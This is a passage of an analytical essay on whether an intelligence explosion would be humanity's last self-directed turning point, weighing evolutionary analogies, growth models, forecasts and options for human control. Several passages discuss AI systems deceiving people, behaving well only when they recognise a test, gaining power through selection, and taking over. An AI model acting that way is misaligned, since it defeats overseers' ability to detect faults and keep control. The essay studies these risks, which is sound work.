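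Other anthropologists dispute the death rates, partly because many of the hunter-gatherers in the record had already lost land to farmers or colonists. The simulation shows only how generosity could have evolved through war. But if Bowles is even partly right, evolution favoured cooperation *within* a group and violence towards everyone else, which would be a bad sign for any group treated as outsiders.

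Our species' encounter with Neanderthals may have been one such fork. In *The choice before us*, part of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes that humans last shared the Earth with other minds that spoke and built technology about 40,000 years ago, and that those minds died out wholly or partly because of us. Neanderthals made spears, hunted large animals together and seem to have cared for their injured. Since both species cooperated and used tools, those traits can't by themselves explain why ours survived. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich suspects that modern humans had larger and better connected populations. *Homo erectus* also made tools and went extinct, though it lasted several times as long as our species has so far.

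Humans are the only species that can write about what evolution favoured. Doing so takes language, which needs at least two speakers, and a tool to write with. We would therefore find cooperation and tools in our own ancestry whether evolution usually favours them or almost never does. Traits that evolved many times independently avoid this problem, so the many separate origins of multicellular life are stronger evidence than human ancestry.

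Miles ignores the problem when he calculates the odds. He says that one species out of more than a billion has escaped what he calls a world without compassion, and infers that AI built by copying biology is a billion times more likely to lack compassion than to have it. But we can't infer from the number of species that lack a trait how likely a new and very different kind of thing is to lack it. By the same reasoning, an AI system would be a billion times more likely to be unable to write a sonnet than able to. The count is also doubtful, since de Waal, whom Miles quotes, reported that chimpanzees console the victims of attacks by putting their arms round them.

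### The human and the lion

What the record implies about AI depends partly on whether human power came from individual minds or from shared tools and knowledge. In *Tool use and intelligence*, Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, two researchers on long-term risk, debate the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. Baumann replies that a person without technology rules the Earth no more than a lion does. He attributes the human advantage to weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution to develop. He adds that billions of people have worked to make humans more powerful, while nobody has done so for lions.

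Gloor objects that a lion couldn't use the tools if it had them. He thinks that even if society devoted itself to producing highly capable chimpanzees, they wouldn't achieve much. In his view, tools multiply the advantage of being clever. A superintelligence in the Stone Age would probably run out of electricity before it achieved anything, but today it could use existing computer networks, factories and written knowledge. So he expects a rapid takeover by AI to become easier as technology advances.

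They disagree less than they seem to. Baumann accepts that intelligence and power are correlated today, and that a system smarter than humans would have a decent chance of dominating them. He doubts that machines will surpass people at everything at once, and thinks much of what people know isn't written down or needs a body to use. Language models have weakened this objection, since they are trained on much of what people have written, but skills that people pick up by working beside one another are still harder for them to learn.

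If human power came from shared culture, that is not much comfort, because AI can inherit the knowledge our ancestors took hundreds of thousands of years to accumulate.

Humans became far more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years of the two lineages separating, and some people infer that AI could also become far more capable very suddenly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for culture or technology, so a small change could make a huge difference once evolution began to favour them. AI developers aim for usefulness from the start, so he expects it to rise more smoothly.

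Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, asks why chimpanzees have so little culture. He gives a 45 percent chance that evolution overlooked something useful, a 40 percent chance that advanced culture is of little use to animals without other human abilities, and a 15 percent chance that culture was too complicated for chimpanzees to acquire. Small improvements in copying could matter a great deal. A skill that passes correctly from one animal to the next 90 percent of the time lasts for about ten copies on average, and at 95 percent it lasts for about twenty. If such improvements explain the jump to human culture, the jump came from how culture works rather than from an oversight, and deliberate effort wouldn't necessarily have made it more gradual.

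Ngo adds that developers can overlook things too, as AI researchers did when they neglected neural networks for years. He draws only a small conclusion about AI from this, which seems right. The human case shows that abrupt change is possible, but we can't estimate how likely it is from one example whose cause is unknown.

### AI as another joining

Agüera y Arcas counts more transitions than Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did, including farming, cities and the industrial revolution, which he calls a symbiosis between humans and heat engines. He thinks AI may be the next. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, can walk into the jungle with nothing and come out three days later with baskets of food, but a New Yorker can no more survive without the city than a cell can without the body. To show the extent of this dependence, he imagines a nuclear weapon exploding high above the United States and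 destroying its electronics. This would be a non-event for the Pirahã and would have been an inconvenience for most Americans in 1924, but today it would soon cause mass death.

This is good evidence of dependence, but a major transition in the strict sense also requires the parts to stop reproducing separately. People still have children without the help of language models, and companies can copy models without any human reproduction. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did in the first complex cells. The institute calls the idea speculative.

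Even if such a joining happened, it would matter a great deal which part humans played. The bacteria that became mitochondria have been very successful by one measure, because they live in nearly every cell of every animal, but they make no decisions. A future in which people were numerous, well supplied and as powerless as mitochondria would count as cooperation in the biologist's sense, but under the claim about the last human decisions it would count as a loss of control.

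Evans and colleagues think humans would keep a real share of power. They want institutions in which AI systems and people check one another, much as courts check ministers. To support the social view of intelligence, they report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like an internal debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. Training that rewards only correct answers increases this behaviour, and when the researchers strengthened it, the models reasoned more accurately.

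The finding suggests that argument helps thinking even inside one machine. It doesn't show that AI systems with different goals will cooperate with one another, still less with people, because the voices in one model's reasoning have no separate interests to reconcile. Machines could also form a highly cooperative society without us. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how many AI agents might combine into a superintelligent collective, as people combine into companies. If specialisation and coordination make human societies clever, AI systems can use them too, and they can also copy themselves and communicate much faster. So humans could still lose even if Premise 3 is true.

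### What selection among AI systems would favour

Hendrycks reaches his conclusion by a different route in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection acts on any population, with or without genes, whose members vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how many copies they leave. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and keep those that do well. Competing companies and armies will prefer systems that bring them profit or power. Hendrycks expects this pressure to produce AI agents that take over human roles, deceive people, and gain power for themselves. He calls such traits selfish in the biological sense, meaning they help a system spread at others' expense, whatever it feels or intends.

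What made humans kind to one another may not make AI systems kind to humans. Animals help relatives because relatives share their genes, but an AI system's nearest relatives are other AI systems. People return favours because they expect to need one another again, and a machine far more capable than a person might gain little by returning that person's favours. By this argument, AI systems could repeat the pattern in Bowles's simulation, with humans as the outsiders.

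Even weak selection matters when copying is fast. Suppose one system in 1,000 has a grasping trait that gives it 5 percent more copies in each generation. Such systems become the majority after about 142 generations. That would take around 3,500 years for humans, at 25 years per generation, but only about twelve years for systems with a new generation every month.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that this looks more like domestication. People choose which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient ones. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, Dmitri Belyaev allowed only the tamest foxes to breed, and within a few generations some were wagging their tails at people. In the example above, if developers found and deleted a tenth of the grasping systems in every generation, the 5 percent advantage of the rest wouldn't make up for the loss, and the trait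 would slowly disappear. Boudry and Friederich would agree with Hendrycks if AI systems started to reproduce without human supervision.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. AI systems might evolve much faster than living things, because they could pass on what they had learned and improve their own design instead of waiting for random mutations. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which evolvable AI would "replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement isn't a joining of units, so it would not be a major transition by the definition he helped to create, but it would be just as dangerous. Boudry has also answered this paper, calling AI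 "domesticated, not feral" and "not yet" a Darwinian threat in his title.

The breeder's advantage is smaller than it looks, because breeders can select only for what they can see. A fox can't fake tameness in order to be bred, but a capable AI system might behave well because it recognises a test. Deleting the systems that fail would then leave the ones that hide their faults. Competition also limits the breeder's freedom, as Vinge thought it would limit safety rules. If customers prefer effective systems to obedient ones, market demand determines which systems are selected, even though people make every individual decision.

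Müller and colleagues want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be centralised, absolute and complete. That would keep humans in control of selection, but it would also require someone to hold a power that a would-be dictator would want.

No breeder guided evolution, and Christiano notes that it can't select skills for their future value to a creature's distant descendants. No cell chose to take in the bacteria that became mitochondria, and no ape chose to develop language. The outcomes at those forks therefore show what spread under the conditions of the time, not what would have been wise to choose. People can still choose some of the conditions for AI, such as who may copy a system, which versions to keep and how much to let it do unsupervised. If they leave those choices to competition, the next fork will be much more like the earlier ones.

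## Whether an intelligence explosion is near

An intelligence explosion could make the present the last period whose outcome humans decide only if it comes within a few decades. If it is a century away, people not yet born will decide how it goes. If it never comes, humans may still lose control gradually, but the main reason to think the present is special no longer holds.

Writers also disagree about what counts as an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a speed-up that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, which almost nobody expects outside a mathematical model. The paper mostly covers self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI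 keeps speeding up AI progress even if people add no more researchers or computing power. The first definition suits the last-fork argument best, because that argument depends on how little time people would have to react.

### How progress could speed itself up

A company can deploy improved AI software almost immediately, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore focus on software.

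Let r be the number of times software doubles in quality each time researchers double the total effort they have ever put into it. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that software twice as good does twice as much research per month. Each doubling of quality then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI systems work twice as fast. It therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

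times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, progress speeds up, and if r is below 1, it slows down. The table supposes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as good.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | 7 years | 27 years |
| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | 2.4 years | 12 years |
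| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 28 percent shorter | About 10 days | 1.7 years |

"Quality" here usually means efficiency, the amount of work the software can do on the same chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that such a model describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of artificial researchers keeps growing but they needn't become any cleverer. If many ordinary researchers can't replace one brilliant one, the model may understate what cleverer systems would add.

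AI could still do the work of far more researchers than the thousands the leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, each day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. If AI systems could match expert researchers using the same number of tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way.

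Progress could also become very fast without feedback of this kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total mental work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster, partly because companies keep buying chips. Suppose AI does 1 percent as much research as people do, and that ratio grows 25-fold a year. AI would do a quarter as much as people after one year and about six times as much after two. A value of r below 1 would count against a self-sustaining explosion, but it wouldn't rule out a few years of very rapid change while the money for chips lasted.

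### How well anyone knows r

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made later that year for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three ranges include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

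Using the average of the central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. Five weeks would then bring as much progress as a year does now. The calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it makes progress less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If it made progress exactly twice as fast and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. So this assumption makes some difference, but much less than whether r is 0.7 or 1.9.

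More seriously, the estimates of r may credit better software with gains that came from more chips, because they come from years in which computing power grew enormously. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a great improvement when there is plenty of computing power but only a small one when there is little. If computing power stopped growing, r might be lower than these estimates. On the other hand, the estimates mostly leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, which could bias the result either way.

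### Chips, data and waiting

Full automation would give AI companies far more researchers but not, by itself, more computers for their experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models and most of the rest for experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and millions of artificial researchers might improve these predictions, but the benefits of some ideas may only appear in enormous models.

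Tasks that AI can't do could also stop the acceleration. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that stage free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress is fast until the part AI hasn't improved limits it.

Data is another limit. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have worked around this by letting models make many attempts and learn from the ones that a computer can check. This approach partly suits AI research, since a system can often test whether a change made training cheaper, but it suits medicine and politics much less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI might accelerate in narrow skills, including improving AI, without accelerating in most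 paid work. An explosion of that kind would be a weaker candidate for the last turning point that humans decide, unless narrow skills such as hacking were enough to gain power over people or the gains eventually spread to other work.

The last limit is the time each improvement takes. In the table, doublings keep getting shorter when r is above 1, and infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord objects that improvement comes in steps, because a company has to build a better system before that system can start work on the next one. He calls the time this takes the generation time. He compares it to a microphone picking up its own sound from a speaker 30 metres away, where the volume jumps about every tenth of a second because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone.

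Call the generation times T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and the improvements they bring ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If successive improvements take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years, and capability would grow without limit in that time even if every improvement were the same size. If no improvement can take less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and capability stays finite however large each one is.

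This rules out an explosion in the strict sense unless generation times can shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks highly unlikely. It doesn't rule out the kind that Chan and colleagues fear. Major training runs can take three months or more, but four systems in a year, each ten times as capable as the last, would still bring a 10,000-fold gain. Companies can also improve a trained model without starting again. In practice, much depends on how short the cycle can get, and there is little direct evidence about that.

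### What AI systems do in the laboratories

AI systems can now do a good deal of AI research, but most of the figures on how much they do come from the companies that sell the systems. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

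The share of code written by AI is easy to misread, because research involves more than writing code and AI may write more code than a person would. The 26 percent figure is more relevant, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Chan and colleagues aren't entirely independent of the companies either. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped write the report with the 80 percent figure. The figures shouldn't be dismissed for these reasons, but outsiders should check them.

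Test results are mixed. Models generally beat people on problems with a clear score to improve, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. They still do badly on complex debugging, and GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI, its developer, can finish in hours or days. Anthropic compared people and models at choosing the next step in AI research. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This is some evidence that models have research judgement, though choosing a next step is easier than choosing a good problem.

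How companies use their computing power may reveal more than their public statements. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It could have used those chips to run experiments or serve customers, so it must think the coding systems are useful. But OpenAI didn't report the share itself, which may still be small if it started near zero.

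### Nine percent and fifteen percent

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the feedback already sustains itself. They multiply three quantities:

(software gain per unit of research growth) × (research gain per unit of AI capability) × (capability gain per unit of software growth).

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is more than 1. They put the first at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and get about 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

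They then compare this with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. One trial that year found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Anthropic's engineers have since said that AI makes them four times as productive, which is about 9 percent a point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated. Technical workers in a wider survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent a point.

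If the 9 percent figure is right, doubling the efficiency of AI software now raises research effort by about 48 percent. In the simple model with full automation, research effort would double. So a self-sustaining acceleration was probably not under way in September 2026.

That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent makes it look. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If that is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7 percent and Anthropic's engineers are already past it. An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came in the last five points, the recent rate was about 15 percent. Nobody has shown that it did, but Cunningham and colleagues think the rate has been rising. Chan and colleagues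 go further and say newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### What forecasters expect

Clark estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations to about the same date. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long the tasks they can complete take people. This length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend continues, AI could do research projects lasting several months by the middle of 2028. But the trend could change speed again, and test tasks are tidier than real research.

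In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster gave an 8 percent chance. Both groups answered before the evidence from 2026 was available.

These forecasts are about different events, so they disagree less than they seem to. Someone could accept Clark's 60 percent, give automation a one in three chance of tripling the pace, and arrive at the experts' 20 percent. Even if machines could design better machines, an explosion would not follow if r were too low or something else held progress back, although Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

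In February 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in mid-2030. By July 2026, their forecast had moved later, to October 2032. However, the question includes robotics tests, such as assembling a model car, and an AI system could take over AI research without being able to pass them.

The evidence makes an intelligence explosion within ten years a serious possibility, and MacAskill's estimate of more than one in three is defensible. It doesn't support near-certainty in either direction, because researchers have hardly measured the most important quantities.

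### The sceptics' case

Thorstad made the fullest philosophical case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks the claim that one will happen is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also doubts it because, among other reasons, good ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and machines run into limits on energy and materials. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places him among critics who find too little support for the premises about accelerating growth, or about what more intelligence would achieve in practice.

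His best example of the first is the computer chip. Keeping up the usual pace of improvement took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Over those years, chip density doubled about 21 times while yearly research effort doubled only about four times, so r was roughly 5. People did that research, with ever more expensive equipment, so chips weren't improving themselves, but the example shows that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1.

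Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, such as a similar number of chess rating points for each doubling. The Epoch index likewise rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Whether steady gains on the index can sustain an acceleration depends on how much each point raises research productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues want to measure. An increase of 15 percent per point would be enough, while 3 percent would be far too little.

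The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to spread about as slowly. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will go through similar stages, as developers turn new methods into useful products and organisations then change how they work. They expect people to be slowest to trust AI where mistakes are dangerous.

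There is good evidence that AI is spreading slowly. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues reported the same year that AI agents had become only slightly more reliable as their test scores rose, which is one reason firms hesitate to adopt them.

But AI research may be the exception. It is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know the work well and don't need to persuade cautious customers. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore a much better objection to the view that AI will soon transform the whole economy than to the view that it will soon speed up its own development. It would matter more to AI research if companies needed the revenue from wide adoption to pay for chips. Public opposition could also slow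 research by stopping companies from building data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that they could be wrong. In a joint essay in 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect superintelligence soon, they agreed that if someone built and deployed AI in the next few years that could do nearly everything people can, it would not be a normal technology. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that will happen, and the history of electricity is weak evidence either way.

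### Would an early explosion make the present more influential?

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, MacAskill and Taylor argue that an earlier intelligence explosion would not obviously let people do more about it now. They accept that few people are working on the problem and that a hurried explosion is more likely to end with machines in control, but they don't think these points are enough to settle the question. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and ask in which of them effort made now would do the most good. That is close to asking how influential the present would be in each.

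They separate two ways of doing good:

value of preventing a takeover = cut in the risk of AI takeover × value of a future without one

value of improving the future = improvement in a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover.

Reducing the risk of AI takeover may be easier in the 2027 world, because the danger is greater and fewer other people will have worked on it. But the future being saved might be worth less, because a very fast explosion could let a handful of people seize power even if the machines obeyed humans. The 2045 world allows more time to prepare, but MacAskill and Taylor think China is more likely to lead in it, which they expect would concentrate power more. Each of them estimated how good a future without AI takeover would be, as a fraction of the best possible future.

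| Full automation by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

By these figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may manage the larger cut. Donors probably can't, because new projects take time to put money to use. For work on improving the future, they tentatively favour preparing for 2045, since humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to get ready.

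The table's results could easily change. Taylor and MacAskill differ by a factor of about four on most of the estimates, and they admit that on another day they could have put 2027 first. The argument about funding is stronger because it relies only on the fact that organisations can't grow overnight. An early intelligence explosion would make the present a more influential time for some people and a less influential one for others, which fits MacAskill's older point that influence depends on the person as well as the time.

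If the 2035 world is four times as likely as the 2027 one, a project that helps only in 2027 has to cut the risk there by five or six times as much to be as worthwhile as one that helps only in 2035. Delaney concludes in *What timelines to act on* that people at the leading AI companies and in key government jobs should plan more for very early dates, and high-school students for late ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities.

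### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a measurement of how much each new model adds to research. A company could randomly assign its teams the old model or the new one and compare what they achieve over several months. If gains stayed well above 15 percent for each point on the Epoch index, a self-sustaining acceleration would be likely. If they stayed at 3 or 4 percent while the models kept improving, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. Self-reported productivity can't answer the question, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

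A second experiment would test how much computing power limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of labour and computing power at random or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieves little, adding millions of artificial ones won't achieve much either. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Almost no public data exist on the last.

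The clearest evidence of an intelligence explosion would be if software kept improving faster and faster after a shortage of electricity or money had stopped computing power from growing. That would be hard to explain unless r were above 1. If progress slowed along with the supply of chips, the historical estimates of r were probably too high. It would also help to know whether the time between new systems is falling from months to weeks, and whether progress on easily checked tasks carries over to work that computers can't check.

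Most of this evidence would have to come from inside the companies, and quickly. If progress can become ten times faster in 17 months, an annual report would show the public the figures only once during that time.

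## Who would make the later choices

Calling the intelligence explosion the last turning point humans control implies that they controlled some earlier ones. People deliberately shaped the world religions, the abolition of slavery and the first years of the nuclear age, but they foresaw little of what followed. The intelligence explosion could therefore be both the first and the last turning point of its size that humans control.

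### Whether people have steered before

*On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes the past as a series of forces, each of which produced the next without aiming to. Physics led to life, and evolution led to culture. Early culture was nearly as blind as evolution, since people copied whatever seemed to work and made cheese, for example, long before they knew about bacteria.

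People can now plan on a large scale, as they did to eradicate smallpox. But they understand little about the long-run effects of their actions, mostly care about the near future, and find it hard to act together. The modern world, with its nuclear weapons and changing climate, is probably not what people in the 1870s hoped to leave their great-great-grandchildren. Some of its largest features are things nobody set out to create. Factory farming, for example, grew out of millions of separate decisions to buy meat.

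The essay defines the Choice Transition as a shift after which someone deliberately controls which new forces shape the world. A person, government or coalition could bring this about with enough power, foresight, concern for the distant future and ability to carry out its plans. Whoever gained control could block any new force that threatened their position, so the shift would probably be permanent. It needn't involve a single ruler, because well-informed voters in a democracy might also bring it about.

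AI could help people direct the future by improving their forecasts and negotiations. It could also direct the future itself, or make competition so fierce that nobody could.

### When competition decides

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the last of these an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. A given area of land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming peoples grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers themselves. Early farmers ate worse and were ill more often, so most people would probably have refused the change if given the choice.

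Assadi thinks any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate states could agree to limit such practices, as they did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors, as people on the most remote islands could until farmers had ships that could reach them.

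No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might be a tyranny with no outside rival to topple it. Agreements between states often fail because neither side can trust the other to keep its word. Two rivals might solve this by building a machine together to enforce their treaty, but each would have to worry that the other had tampered with it. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers had to write nuclear inspection software that looked sound but secretly falsified results. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

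He combines the three conditions in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Someone who gives the three conditions chances of 30, 40 and 30 percent gets 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about a 29 percent chance that none of them holds. To bring that down to 5 percent, they would have to give each condition a chance of about 63 percent.

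This is a lower bound only if competition is certain to win when all three conditions fail, and that assumption seems too strong. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. The restrictions probably cost these countries money, but their rivals haven't driven them out. Assadi replies that rapid technological change may protect such choices for now, because no practice stays advantageous long enough to spread everywhere. If he is right, human choice could be in more danger after technology stops improving than it is today, even if people handle the arrival of AI well.

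### Five possible deciders

If competition doesn't settle everything, somebody will have to choose. These are the main candidates.

| Who decides | What has to happen first | How soon | Would humans be in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced humans who limit AI | The main powers agree on limits and can check them | National laws within a few years, a treaty probably later | Yes, including over whether to lift the limits |
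| Unenhanced humans with AI advisers | The advisers become reliable and loyal | It has already begun | Yes, if they can still judge when to refuse the advice |
| Enhanced humans | Enhancement brings large gains, and any selected children grow up | The mid-2040s for embryos chosen now | Yes, if altered humans count |
| Emulated human minds | Someone scans a human brain and runs it as software | Probably decades, unless AI speeds up the research | Only if a copy of a human mind counts |
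| AI systems | People hand over power or lose it | Possibly within ten years | Only through the goals people gave the systems |

### Limits on AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants unenhanced humans to stay in charge. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks people should build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. His proposal would allow a system that designs drugs far better than any chemist, for example, as long as it can't also run a company by itself.

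To enforce this, governments would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. They would also make developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because only a few companies make the specialised chips, and the caps could be built into those chips.

A fixed cap would weaken over time. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year, after five years the same chips could do what would now take 243 times as much computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research on better software, which is much harder to detect than a data centre.

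Aguirre doesn't permanently rule out more independent systems. He thinks people might choose to build them once they know how to do so safely, but that humanity as a whole should make that decision. His plan would therefore leave the choice to later humans, who might know more.

### Humans with AI advisers

People could make the later choices with advice from AI. They already use such advice, so this would need no new agreement. *On the emergence of history's reins* suggests that AI assistants could also negotiate for people and organisations and bring back deals for them to approve. To protect secrets, the two sides could create AI negotiators for a single deal and delete them afterwards.

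As the advisers improve, it becomes harder to say who is in control. Suppose a minister gets 90 percent of yes-or-no decisions right, her adviser gets 99 percent right, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the adviser is right about 11 times out of 12. She can still overrule it, but if she wants good results and has no other information, she would never have a reason to.

That might be fine if the adviser were trying to serve her interests. If it weren't, its excellent record would make her less likely to notice. She would need an independent check, such as advisers from rival developers, and enough understanding to know which adviser to believe.

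### Enhanced humans

People could try to keep up with the machines by becoming more intelligent themselves. The method closest to use is embryo selection, in which parents who use IVF choose among their embryos with a score that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain in IQ points is roughly

gain = k × 15 × √(R²/2).

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ scores, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The factor k rises slowly with the number of embryos, from 1.16 for five to 1.54 for ten. R² is halved because children of the same parents vary only about half as much genetically as the population does.

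In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the possible gains from a score that predicts IQ very well. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires an R² of 0.5.

| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points |

The scores available so far are much worse. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selection would add only about 2.5 points on average. They also found that, in real families with many children, the child with the highest genetic score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

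In 2024, the Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was telling customers they could gain more than six points by choosing among ten embryos. By the formula, that gain would require a score that explains about 14 percent of the variation. Scores partly reflect family circumstances, so they often predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, and actual gains could be smaller.

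The delay is a bigger problem than the size of the gain. If parents chose an embryo in January 2027, the child would be about five in October 2032, when Metaculus forecasters expect the first general AI system, and would not turn 18 until the autumn of 2045.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered getting much larger gains by making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells and repeating the selection over many generations in the laboratory. They thought ten rounds might add as much as 130 points, though nobody knows whether the estimates still hold so far outside the normal range. Biologists have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but by 2025 they had not made working human eggs that way, and any children born using the method would take about two decades to grow up.

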